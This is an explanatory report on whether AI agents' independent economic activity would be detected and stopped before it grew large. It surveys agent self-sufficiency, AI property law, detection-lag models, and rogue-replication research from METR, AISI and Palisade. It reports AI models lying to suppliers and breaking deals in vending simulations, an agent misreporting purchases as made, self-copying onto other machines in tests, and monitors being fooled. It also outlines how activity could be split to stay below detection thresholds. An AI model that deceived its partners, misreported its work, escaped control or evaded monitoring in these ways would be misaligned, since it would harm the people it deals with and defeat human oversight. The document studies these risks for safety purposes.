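# Will AI systems' independent economic activity be noticed and acted on before it becomes large?

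## The question, and a simple model of its timing

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software, such as sending payments or running code, with little human input at each step. For example, an agent with a card number can choose a flight and pay for it, while an ordinary chatbot would only list flights. Most current agents run on large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, with added software that lets the model browse the web, run code and use outside services, some of which move money. Agents can now pay bills, trade, run small businesses and control cryptocurrency, and in 2026 some took resources that nobody had given them.

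An AI system has independent economic influence when it directs money, computing power, labour or market outcomes and no human effectively decides how it does so. This influence probably does little harm while it is small, but it would be hard to undo once it was large, because workers, suppliers and customers would depend on the system and it could buy the computing power it needs to keep running. The question is therefore whether developers, banks, regulators or the public would notice such activity while it was still small and limit it before it grew large.

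### Four degrees of economic independence

The least independent kind of agent spends money only for a purpose and within limits that its user has set. It might reorder up to $50 of printer ink a month, with each purchase appearing on the user's own statement.

An agent that manages an account for an owner who rarely checks it can leave exactly the same paperwork as one whose owner checks often. The owner could step in on any day but in practice does not, so the agent's choices stand. Independent economic influence begins with this inattention, and it doesn't require the agent to have unusual abilities or break any rules.

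An agent goes further when it pays for its own operation. A self-sustaining agent earns enough to cover the computing power it runs on. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write the break-even condition as:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the revenue the agent can expect over some period. The costs, in order, are for running the model, using outside tools, renting computers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. An owner who loses interest in an agent normally stops paying its bills, and the agent then stops running. An agent that earns more than it costs can keep running without the owner's money. The sums involved may be small. Qu and colleagues cite one model, MiniMax M2.5, with a reported operating cost of about a dollar an hour in some configurations. At that price, an agent running day and night would have to earn roughly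 $730 a month. In April 2026, however, they found only limited evidence that agents could support themselves for long.

The most independent agent is one that no human can stop. A self-sustaining agent on a single rented server doesn't qualify, because the hosting company can switch the server off however much money the agent has. Qu and colleagues argue that this changes once an agent can rent new machines and start copies of itself on them faster than anyone removes the copies, a condition they write as λ_spawn > λ_takedown. Their own scale also has four levels but divides agents differently. It puts every agent that depends on a human sponsor on one level, and it separates the most independent agents by whether their copies can also rework their own methods as conditions change.

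These degrees rank agents by independence, not by the size of their economic activity. A company's neglected purchasing agent could direct millions of dollars a month, while a self-sustaining agent might earn barely enough to pay for its servers. The purchasing agent would matter more to the economy, but the self-sustaining agent would be more likely to keep running if people lost interest in it.

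### Whose money it is in law

An AI system generally cannot own anything, because an owner must be a legal person, meaning a human being or an entity, such as a company, that can hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Legal systems do not currently recognise AI software as a legal person, as Qu and colleagues note, and liability usually falls on the people who develop, deploy or operate it. They give the example of a federal judge in Florida who in 2025 declined to dismiss a product liability suit against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide.

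Some American states have passed laws denying personhood to AI. Idaho was the first, in 2022. Its statute, discussed in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), also denies personhood to nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". North Dakota and Utah followed. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counted at least nine state legislatures that had introduced or enacted laws against AI personhood, consciousness or moral status by June 2026. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts twelve states with such bills or related ones since 2022, and lists Tennessee as a fourth state to pass one.

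Some of the bills deal with money directly. One before the Ohio General Assembly would bar AI systems from owning, controlling or holding title to any property, including financial accounts and digital assets. Another clause, quoted in the commentary *Ohio House Bill 469*, would attribute assets linked to an AI system to whoever is responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. The bill had gone no further than a House committee, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' page *House Bill 469*. A Missouri bill would similarly bar AI systems from ownership, according to a summary from the Missouri House of Representatives. The EU withdrew its proposal for "electronic personhood", according to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026).

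An agent's money normally appears in records as the money of some person or company. This helps anyone looking for a responsible human, but it hides whether the agent is acting independently. A bank statement names the customer but does not show who or what chose the payments, so it looks the same whether the owner approves every transfer or has not logged in for a year.

Delaware is considering a partial exception. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, describe an "artificial intelligence company" in which an AI agent would manage daily affairs. Both are promoting the plan. Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the partnership behind it, and Patibanda-Sanchez is the Secretary of State. Under the proposal, the company would hold the property and the agent would only direct its use, although WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* describes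 the agent as able to own assets. Each company would have a single member, a person or another legal entity, with a duty to keep it adequately capitalised.

The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would require the company's founding certificate to name this member and state that an AI agent manages the business, which would make AI management a matter of public record. However, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that the plan would exempt many records that companies give to the regulators from the state's freedom of information law. Legal scholars have also raised other objections. WHYY quotes David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania, who worries about "outsourcing liability", while Patibanda-Sanchez answers that the aim is to define where liability falls. The bill is still a proposal,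 and Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) reports that it is waiting for the legislature to return in January 2027. Government Technology reports that Patibanda-Sanchez told the state's AI commission that an agent probably could not start a limited liability company under the existing rules, because of the "human touches" involved.

Cryptocurrency weakens the link between money and a name. A wallet is software that holds the keys to cryptocurrency, and whoever has the keys can spend the funds. An agent with the keys therefore in practice controls money that it cannot legally own, and the wallet need not carry any human's name.

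Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines an automated newsletter that gathers articles, sends them to subscribers, collects payments and settles its own bills. If the record of its owners were lost, the software could keep running. Fagan would apply the old property rule of first possession, so that whoever first gains access to an ownerless system and takes custody of it becomes its owner, with a bounty where the system is not worth having. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers the same kind of system, one that pays its own server costs, and suggests a limited legal personhood modelled on maritime law. Both proposals are meant to give a court someone or something to act against. Qu and colleagues point out a danger in the second approach, which is that full personhood could shield the people who set the system running. They propose that authorities freeze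 or seize the agent's funds and still hold those people liable.

### Detection, attribution and response

The detection lag is the time between the start of an activity and when someone able to act on it notices. For example, if a customer's account began sending several hundred small payments in March and the bank's fraud team noticed them in May, the lag was two months.

The team still does not know that software chose the payments. Attribution means establishing that an AI system made the decision, which system it was, and who is responsible for it. Any of these steps can fail on its own. The team may trace the account to a company but not to its owner, since many American states do not require limited liability companies to disclose their owners, as *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes. Or it may find the owner and learn that the owner had no idea what the agent was doing. Existing legal doctrine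 traces harm to a principal, the person or company on whose behalf an agent acts. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) discusses agents for which this method fails because they have no accountable principal, either by design or because they have outlived or become detached from the human they once served. Qu and colleagues expect that an agent that copies itself and alters its own methods over a long period would drift from its original design, until investigators struggled to connect a harmful act with any particular author.

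The response lag is the time between detection and an action that limits the activity, such as freezing an account or shutting down a server. A public statement or an inquiry does not end the lag, because the payments continue. A response can come without attribution, since the bank can block the account as ordinary fraud and never learn that an AI system was involved. A developer, on the other hand, may know exactly which of its models acted but have no power over the money.

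### How delay competes with growth

A simple model puts these delays on the same scale as the growth of the activity. Suppose the activity doubles every T months. Let D be the size at which somebody could first notice it and S the size that counts as large, both in dollars a month. Getting from D to S takes log₂(S/D) doublings, so:

time available = T × log₂(S/D)

Let L be the total delay, in months, from the moment the activity reaches D, when it first becomes noticeable, to the moment someone limits it. L includes the wait until somebody notices, any time spent on attribution before acting, and the time the action takes. Over this delay, the activity grows by a factor of 2^(L/T). People act in time if L is shorter than the time available.

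The figures below are invented and only show how the model behaves. If D is $10,000 a month and S is $100 million a month, S is 10,000 times D, or 13.3 doublings.

| Doubling time (T) | Time from $10,000 to $100 million a month | Growth during a 3-month delay | Growth during a 24-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 53 months | 1.7 times | 64 times |
| 1 month | 13 months | 8 times | 16.8 million times |

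Whether a slow response comes too late depends on how fast the activity grows. If it doubles every four months, a two-year delay lets it grow by a factor of 64, from $10,000 to $640,000 a month. That is still far below the line for "large", so the response would be soon enough. If the activity doubles every month, a three-month delay lets it reach $80,000 a month, but a two-year delay is far too long, since the activity passes $100 million a month after 13 months.

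It also depends on D. If nobody could notice activity below $1 million a month, only 6.6 doublings would remain, which would take 27 months at the slower rate and less than 7 at the faster. At the slower rate, the two-year delay that looked comfortable would now end with activity at $64 million a month. Making activity visible at a tenth of its former size always gains 3.3 doublings, which is 13 months at the slower rate and little more than 3 at the faster. Better monitoring therefore adds the least time when growth is fast and time is already short, and a quicker response may help more in that case.

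The doubling time also depends on takedowns. Suppose, again with invented rates, that each running copy of an agent starts an average of 0.7 new copies a month. With no removals, the number of copies doubles about once a month. If hosting companies remove an average of 0.5 copies per running copy each month, net growth falls to 0.2 per copy and the doubling time rises to about three and a half months. That gives everyone over three times as long to deal with the activity. It shrinks only when removals outpace new copies, the reverse of the condition given by Qu and colleagues.

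### Where the model fails

The model assumes growth, so it doesn't apply to a single large theft. An agent that took $100 million in one transfer would go from nothing to "large" immediately, so watching for small sums would be useless. Any protection would have to come from limits set on the agent or the account beforehand, or from the power to freeze or reverse the payment afterwards.

Growth also runs out as markets saturate. With monthly doubling and a two-year delay, the formula gives activity of about $168 billion a month, which is implausible for a business that started at $10,000. Customers are finite, copies of the same agent compete with one another, and Qu and colleagues expect profit opportunities to shrink as platforms change their policies and defences adapt. If activity levels off below S, it never becomes large and the delay matters less.

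A ceiling above S, though, adds surprisingly little time. In the standard model of growth towards a ceiling K, the logistic curve, the time from D to S is T × [log₂(S/D) + log₂((K − D)/(K − S))]. If K is $200 million a month, twice the size that counts as large, the second term adds about one doubling, and the wait at the slower rate rises from 53 months to 57. Saturation is therefore a reason to distrust the model's largest numbers, but not to expect much more time before activity reaches $100 million a month.

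The most awkward failure is that D applies to each agent's earnings rather than to their total. Ten thousand agents earning $9,000 a month each would together earn $90 million a month, nearly the size that counts as large, but none would reach the $10,000 at which anyone could notice it. The agents could also be profitable, since running one might cost $730 a month, about a twelfth of what it earns.

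People have long split activity in this way to stay under thresholds, and AI may make it much cheaper. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) carries the abstract of a paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank on what would happen if the law granted AI systems legal personhood. Because AI entities cost almost nothing to create, he argues, their owners could divide activity among many of them, each with very little capital, and capital requirements that apply to each entity separately would become ineffective. The same reasoning seems to apply to any alarm triggered when a single account or company reaches a certain size.

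Somebody has to add the accounts together, and few people can do it. Each bank sees only its own customers. If the ten thousand agents used a hundred banks, each bank would have about a hundred of them, all looking like very small businesses. Zucca also points out that many AI entities would run on the same underlying model. He worries that a shared defect could cause harm everywhere at once, but a shared model might also let its developer see activity that no single bank can, at least where the agents run on the developer's own servers. The developer of a model that anyone can download and run may see nothing.

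D therefore differs between observers. A developer may be able to notice an agent in its first hour, a bank when the sums become unusual for that customer, and the public when a newspaper reports on it. The figures used here are invented, so the evidence has to come from real cases, including the 2026 incidents, for which some delays have been measured. The important facts in each case are what was visible and to whom, how late that person or institution noticed, and what they then did to limit the activity.

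## The scenario of an escaped AI that earns its own money

AI researchers have for years discussed a scenario in which an AI system copies itself out of its developer's computers, earns money and spends it on running more copies. How soon anyone would notice depends partly on how the system gets its first large sum. Building up a small business would take months, which would give people time to notice, but selling something very valuable on the first day would not give them that time.

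### What an escaped system could sell

In *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, Xu and Shulman (2021) imagine that a company, Alpha, spends a trillion dollars training Alice, an AGI (artificial general intelligence), which roughly means a system that can do any mental work a person can. Alice then uploads a copy of itself to the internet. Alpha has to pay an "alignment tax", the extra cost of keeping its own Alice working as intended. The escaped copy doesn't have this cost, so it might grow faster. Xu and Shulman doubt that this alone would let the copy overtake Alpha, because Alpha would start with 100 to 1,000,000 times more resources.

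The post compares the copy to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million. Even if the employee's capital doubled relative to the fund's every year, catching up would take 13 years. Hoagy, a commenter, pointed out that it would take far longer with ordinary investment returns. If the employee earned 10% a year and the fund earned 5%, catching up would take nearly two centuries.

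However, the employee also knows the fund's trading strategies, which may be worth closer to 10% of the fund's wealth than the 0.01% taken in cash. Similarly, an escaped system carries its own weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. Xu and Shulman estimate that a competitor of Alpha's might pay between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion for them. They assume that a monopoly is worth one to three times the cost of training, that competition halves the total profit, and that the competitor wins 10% to 50% of the market. These assumptions seem to give an upper figure of $750 billion, since competition would reduce the value of a $3 trillion monopoly to $1.5 trillion, and the competitor would get at most half of that.

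A sale on this scale might take only one payment, but it would probably be hard to hide. The buyer would be a large company spending at least $50 billion on stolen property, and Alpha would have strong reason to look for it.

The price also depends on scarcity. Another commenter, Ben Pace, noted that two sellers can undercut each other until the price falls to the cost of production, which would shrink profits by much more than half. Xu agreed that in theory perfect competition would push the price towards the cost of producing one more copy, which is very low for software. The market has since moved in this direction. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put freely downloadable models four to eight months behind the best private ones. A buyer willing to wait up to a year could therefore get something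 similar to a stolen model for free. A few months' lead might still be worth a great deal if the system were as powerful as Alice.

Other commenters rejected "resources" as a measure. Donald Hobson argued that an escaped system could steal or sabotage what its rivals own, so their larger starting wealth might not protect them. Daniel Kokotajlo added that the Alice still inside Alpha might refuse to work or quietly undermine the company's plans. He compared the escaped copy to the small groups of conquistadors who defeated much larger powers. If they are right, money would be a poor early sign, because the system could become powerful before it had much in its accounts. But both arguments require a system far better at strategy than the agents researchers have tested so far.

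### From one copy to many

In a less dramatic version of the scenario, an agent starts with nothing valuable to sell and must grow by copying itself. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, calls this rogue replication. In a November 2025 evaluation of an OpenAI model, it defined the threat as AI systems that can acquire and maintain the resources they need to operate independently of humans, and can stop others from shutting those resources down.

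The scenario starts with a person or an AI system obtaining a copy of the model. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), an early attempt to measure the relevant skills, deliberately did not require the model to escape by itself, because its weights might leak or be stolen. If the model is free to download, no theft is needed. A developer may notice a theft, but would have no obvious reason to single out this download from all the others.

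The agent then needs an income, which the 2023 paper suggests could come from freelance work or cybercrime. Freelance work is still difficult for agents. Qu and colleagues cite a test in which a leading agent succeeded at only 2.5% of freelance-style projects. Crime doesn't require work of professional quality, but it creates victims, who may report it to a bank or the police.

With money, the agent can rent computing power, and Qu and colleagues report that a growing number of AI and cloud services accept cryptocurrency. The agent could also use other people's computers without paying. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, compare this to cryptojacking, in which criminals mine cryptocurrency on machines they have broken into. An agent that stole its computing power could operate without earning money, and there would be no payment for a bank to detect. The owners of the machines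 would be best placed to notice.

The last two steps are to make more copies and to resist shutdown. METR expected these to require much more reliability than ordinary work, because the agent would have to keep operating while fraud teams and the police tried to find it.

### How many agents the money could support

At the earlier figure of $730 a month per agent, an income of $1 million a month would keep about 1,370 agents running, or about 137 if each cost ten times as much.

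Growth is much more sensitive because it depends on the gap between earnings and costs. If an agent earns R a week and costs C a week, it takes C/(R − C) weeks to save enough to run one copy for its first week. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. The table starts from that figure and an assumed cost of a dollar an hour, or $168 a week. The other rows are invented variations.

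| Earnings a week | Cost a week | Surplus a week | Time to save for one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $168 | $32 | 5.3 weeks |
| $400 | $168 | $232 | 5 days |
| $200 | $84 | $116 | 5 days |
| $160 | $168 | −$8 | never |

Doubling the earnings or halving the costs makes growth about seven times faster, while a 20% fall in earnings stops it completely. The result therefore depends most on the profit margin, and in particular on whether each new copy earns as much as the last. That seems unlikely for the blog business, because a thousand such agents would publish two million posts a week and compete for the same readers. The platform that paid them would also have good reason to investigate.

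There is also a way in which numbers could help. Crawley and Tanaka model a population of N agents that work together to add more agents. In each round they succeed with probability p(N). A success adds κ new agents for every existing one, and in every round a fraction μ of the agents drops out, for example because defenders find them or their money runs out. If a round lasts τ, then:

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

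The population grows only if p(N) is greater than μ/κ. To use invented figures, suppose κ is 0.5 and μ is 0.1, so the chance of success must be above 20% for the population to grow. If a lone agent succeeds 10% of the time, a small group shrinks. But in the model larger groups fail less often, so a large enough group can succeed more than 20% of the time and start to grow, even though no single agent has improved.

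The group size needed for growth depends heavily on how much cooperation helps. Growth begins at about 15 agents if each doubling of the group reduces its failure rate by 3% (from 90% to about 87% for the first doubling), but at about 3,400 if each doubling reduces it by only 1%.

Crawley and Tanaka present this as a toy theory rather than a forecast. It assumes that agents drop out at the same rate however many there are, but a larger population might be easier to find. Even so, it suggests that a failed outbreak of ten agents would be weak evidence of what a thousand could do. Crawley and Tanaka therefore recommend testing gradually larger groups in controlled conditions.

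### What the tests have found

AISI has tested many of these steps separately. Its tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial firms run on customers. On 11 such tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at installing a copy and keeping it running.

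AISI simplified the tasks and considered the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. A 60% success rate on each of five steps gives an 8% chance of completing all five. The chance is higher if the agent can try again after a failure, but a failed attempt might alert somebody. Models that are able to copy themselves also might not be inclined to. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI had no evidence yet of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously.

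Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the copying steps together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). Agents had to break into another computer and start a working copy there. The best success rate rose from 6% to 81% within a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. Only the downloadable models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models had no access to theirs, so the researchers had them install a different model. No agent had to earn money, so the experiment did not test the economic part of the scenario.

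Palisade built a simulator to show how fast copies might spread if each new copy tried to make more. One run produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. No bank or regulator could respond that quickly. But Palisade assumed an unlimited supply of machines as weakly defended as those in its experiment, and it describes the result as an upper limit.

Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who did not take part in the study, doubts that such an agent would stay hidden on a company network. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he points to the "noise" it would make by sending 100 gigabytes across the network each time it broke into a machine. He thinks the results would look much less frightening on a network with even a medium level of monitoring.

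His objection is weaker for small models on devices that nobody monitors. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, with household devices such as TV boxes. Models with up to 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) could complete many of the steps needed to self-replicate but made mistakes when they had to combine them. Some larger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach this level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

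Such copies would spread slowly, doubling every few days. If they doubled every three days, they would reach 13,000 in about six weeks, which might be long enough for security researchers to notice. Stopping them would be harder, because they would run on thousands of separate devices and no single company could switch them off. They would also pay no rent, so financial monitoring would miss them until they started to trade.

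Large models inside the companies that build them are easier to watch. In November 2025, METR considered it very unlikely that OpenAI's models would become capable of rogue replication within six months, provided that progress stayed on trend. METR's later findings are less reassuring. Its *Progress Report* (June 2026) concludes that agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly could have started a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or sustained it against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible in the following months.

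METR also had a researcher take the place of an AI agent and try to defeat Anthropic's monitoring. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also had access to the researcher's notes. Companies can often read the equivalent notes of their own agents, because current models write out their reasoning when they work on hard problems, but nobody has to read the reasoning of a downloaded model on a private server.

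### Would people act on a warning?

In an older disagreement about what kind of warning people would get, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that AI would have large economic effects before any system could take over. Xu and Shulman quote his reasoning that if a company could raise the money to train a world-conquering system, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to spend half as much six months earlier on a weaker system that could "merely radically transform the world". The weaker system would earn enormous profits, and everybody would see them.

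Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, was more pessimistic. He argued in 2017 that no event would lead people to generally agree that it was time to act. He and Christiano could both be right, since people could see what Christiano expected them to see and still disagree about what it meant.

The evidence from 2026 mostly fits Christiano's order of events, since agents have become commercially useful before they could reliably survive on their own. METR found that agents at AI companies were completing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, at least where progress was easy to check. The same agents were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do, skills an escaped system would need. But the commercial use that provides this warning may also make a particular escaped agent harder to find, because one more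 agent earning money would not look unusual among millions doing so for their owners.

The reaction to Palisade's experiment supports Yudkowsky. According to Futurism, Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, took the results as a sign that the world was quickly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. O'Reilly compared the test environments to "soft jelly". Further experiments can leave room for similar disagreement, because researchers cannot safely settle it by releasing a self-copying agent on the internet.

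Lawmakers have nevertheless acted without general agreement. California now requires the largest AI developers to identify and report incidents involving loss of control, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats loss of control as a risk that developers should assess and reduce. These rules are evidence against the strongest reading of Yudkowsky's view, that nothing happens until everyone is convinced. But they mainly require developers to assess and report, so they may not cover an agent running on a downloaded model.

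### Access without escape

An AI system does not need to escape if its owners give it the access it would gain by escaping. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, expect companies and governments to grant such access for ordinary commercial and strategic reasons. Wider access makes an AI system more useful, and an organisation that refuses to grant it may fall behind its competitors.

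Stix and colleagues call the outcome a "state of vulnerability", in which an advanced AI system has, or could get by itself, enough resources, permissions and ability to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. The trigger could be misalignment, meaning that the system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, or an ordinary malfunction. Some systems might reach this state by getting around their limits, but people could also put them there through a series of reasonable decisions. For example, a company might let an agent order office supplies, then negotiate with suppliers, and finally manage its cash, saving money at each step without anyone deciding to give up control.

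There are early signs of this in finance. AISI examined over 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI agents to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, new tools increasingly let agents carry out transactions such as trades and transfers, rather than only read data. AISI counted what publishers offered and did not check whether the tools worked as described or how much money passed through them.

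Stix and colleagues argue that a society in a state of vulnerability would almost certainly face a loss of control eventually, since nobody can guarantee that a system will never malfunction. This is hard to deny over an unlimited period, but it gives little indication of when the loss would happen. If each deployment carried an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, a thousand deployments would have a 63% chance of producing at least one. At one in a million, the chance would be 0.1%. They do not estimate the probability and rely on the precautionary principle instead. They recommend giving each system only the access it needs, although they expect economic pressure to gradually weaken this rule.

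Their argument matters for detection even if disaster is unlikely. They describe a "suspended" loss of control, in which the conditions for serious harm exist but the harm has not yet happened. One of their examples is an AI system that is accumulating resources. The account would belong to a real company that had authorised the agent to use it, so the developer would have no theft to discover and the bank would have no stranger to identify.

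Such an agent would also be easier to stop than one that had copied itself to thousands of private machines. Its owner could cancel its account access in an afternoon, but would first have to notice a problem and be willing to run the business without it.

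## AI agents given a business to run

How soon an AI system's earnings could become noticeable depends partly on how good such systems are at business. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Mustafa Suleyman (2023), a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed testing this by giving an AI system $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. He proposed this as a replacement for the Turing test, which tests whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. People could still help with formalities such as verifying a bank account or signing legal documents, according to a column carried by Today in the Markets.

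If "a few months" means six, the money would have to grow by about 47% a month, doubling every 55 days. No agent-run business with published results seems to have come close. In 2026, one agent received the same amount, $100,000, to open a shop in San Francisco and lost a large part of it within five months.

### A simulated vending machine

Agents do better in simulation. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems, built Vending-Bench, in which an agent starts with $500 and runs an imaginary vending machine for a year. The agent chooses products, negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the second version, which adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the agent's average year-end bank balance over five runs.

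The task is difficult because it is long. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, and the agent can see only the most recent ones, so it has to keep notes. An agent that loses track of events may misread something routine. In an interview with Latent Space, Andon's founders discuss a run in which Claude tried to call the FBI over the machine's $2 daily charge.

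On a leaderboard from earlier in 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with $7,204, followed by GPT-5.4 with $6,144. Claude finished with more than 14 times its starting $500, a higher multiple than Suleyman asked for, although it took a year. But it gained only about $18 a day, and one vending machine can serve a limited number of customers. An agent that can turn $500 into $7,000 this way might not be able to put $100,000 to use.

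The two human comparisons give opposite impressions. On Andon's chart for the original version, the model Kimi K2 Thinking rose above the line for human performance, according to Aigazine's *Kimi K2 Model Takes Lead on VendingBench as Top Open-Source Performer*. For the second version, Andon estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 a year, about nine times Claude Sonnet 4.6's balance, but no one has confirmed this by playing through the year.

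Andon also runs a competitive version, in which several agents sell on the same street and can email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, in a summer 2026 test against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. This figure isn't comparable with the leaderboard scores, because rivals change what an agent can charge.

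Claude Opus 5 won a vending machine simulation partly by cheating. It broke 11 agreements with its competitors and lied to suppliers, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had proposed a minimum price and then undercut it. Cheating may not be necessary to win, however. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 used "clean tactics" to beat Claude Opus 4.7, which lied to suppliers and denied refunds. This account comes from Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5, and is reported in Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026).

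Newer models are not always better at the task either. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) describes that model as much worse at Vending-Bench than its predecessor, though better aligned than other recent Claude models. A smooth trend line through the scores would therefore be an unreliable way to predict when agents will match a skilled shopkeeper.

### From an office fridge to a shop

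Andon and Anthropic tried the idea in the real world in 2025. In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with some baskets and a tablet for payment. Andon's staff restocked it and, without Claudius knowing, also acted as the wholesaler.

The shop lost money. Claudius ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. For a time, it told people to pay into an account that did not exist.

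Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with losses had largely disappeared by the end of the second phase, after Claudius had received newer models, better tools and machines in New York and London. One of the most useful changes was requiring it to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A second agent, appointed as chief executive, helped less. It granted about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. In one message, it reported revenue of $2,649 for the quarter so far, against a target of $15,000.

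Anthropic doesn't say what the models cost to run, so these profits may not show that Claudius could have covered its own costs. People also approved every purchase and repeatedly caught the agents' bad decisions. One employee pointed out that a proposed contract for onions would break a 1958 law. Another stopped Claudius from hiring a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Customers who tried harder to cheat could do more damage. When Wall Street Journal reporters took over as the customers, they talked the agent into giving away its whole stock, and the machine went bankrupt (Slashdot, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026).

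By June 2026, Lukas Petersson, one of Andon's founders, was much more confident. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports him saying that he did not think humans could do much better than the machine at Anthropic, though he gave no figures. Shortly before he said this, an Andon agent buying supplies for a Fortune conference lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they were not, and ordered everything the night before the event.

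Andon's next trial was far more expensive. The founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month for Andon Market, which opened in San Francisco in April 2026. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that they gave $100,000 and a corporate card to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude. The lease comes to $270,000, so the starting money would cover less than half of the rent. Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders called that unlikely in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

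Luna calculated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays a Bloomberg report. If the $500 means sales, it looks too low, because rent alone is about $250 a day. That would leave about $250 for stock, wages and the cost of running Luna.

Published reports disagree about how much the shop lost. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* relays a New York Times report that the shop was down $62,000 after four months. About a month later, an SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot found that $60,000 was left, which would mean a loss of $40,000. The two reports may count different costs, or one may mix up the amount lost and the amount remaining. By either figure, the shop lost at least $8,000 a month on average. SFGate also reported that the shop's revenue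 was far below the cost of the AI model.

People did much of the work. Felix Carson, a clerk, told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the shop and an AI had a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's instructions because following them would have left the sales floor empty. Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop.

A café in Stockholm has done no better. Andon gave an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, a budget of about $21,000 to run it. The café opened in mid-April 2026 and had taken in more than $5,700 by the following month, but less than $5,000 of the budget remained (PBS, *The barista is human*). Some of the money went on setup costs, but Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves (Landymore 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*) and 120 eggs for a café without a stove (Willison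 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). Andon said Mona ordered too much because old purchases had dropped out of the text it could see, the same weakness that Vending-Bench is designed to test.

Mona was more capable at administration. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised jobs and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. None of this brought in enough customers. By November 2026, the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). Ten sales would have to average $20 each to match the roughly $200 a day the café took in its first weeks. Many early customers probably came out of curiosity about the AI and did not return.

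On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in, leaving Mona nothing to pay for coffee, rent or baristas. Running the model is only the first of the agent's costs in Qu and colleagues' break-even condition.

### Trade among agents that can run out of energy

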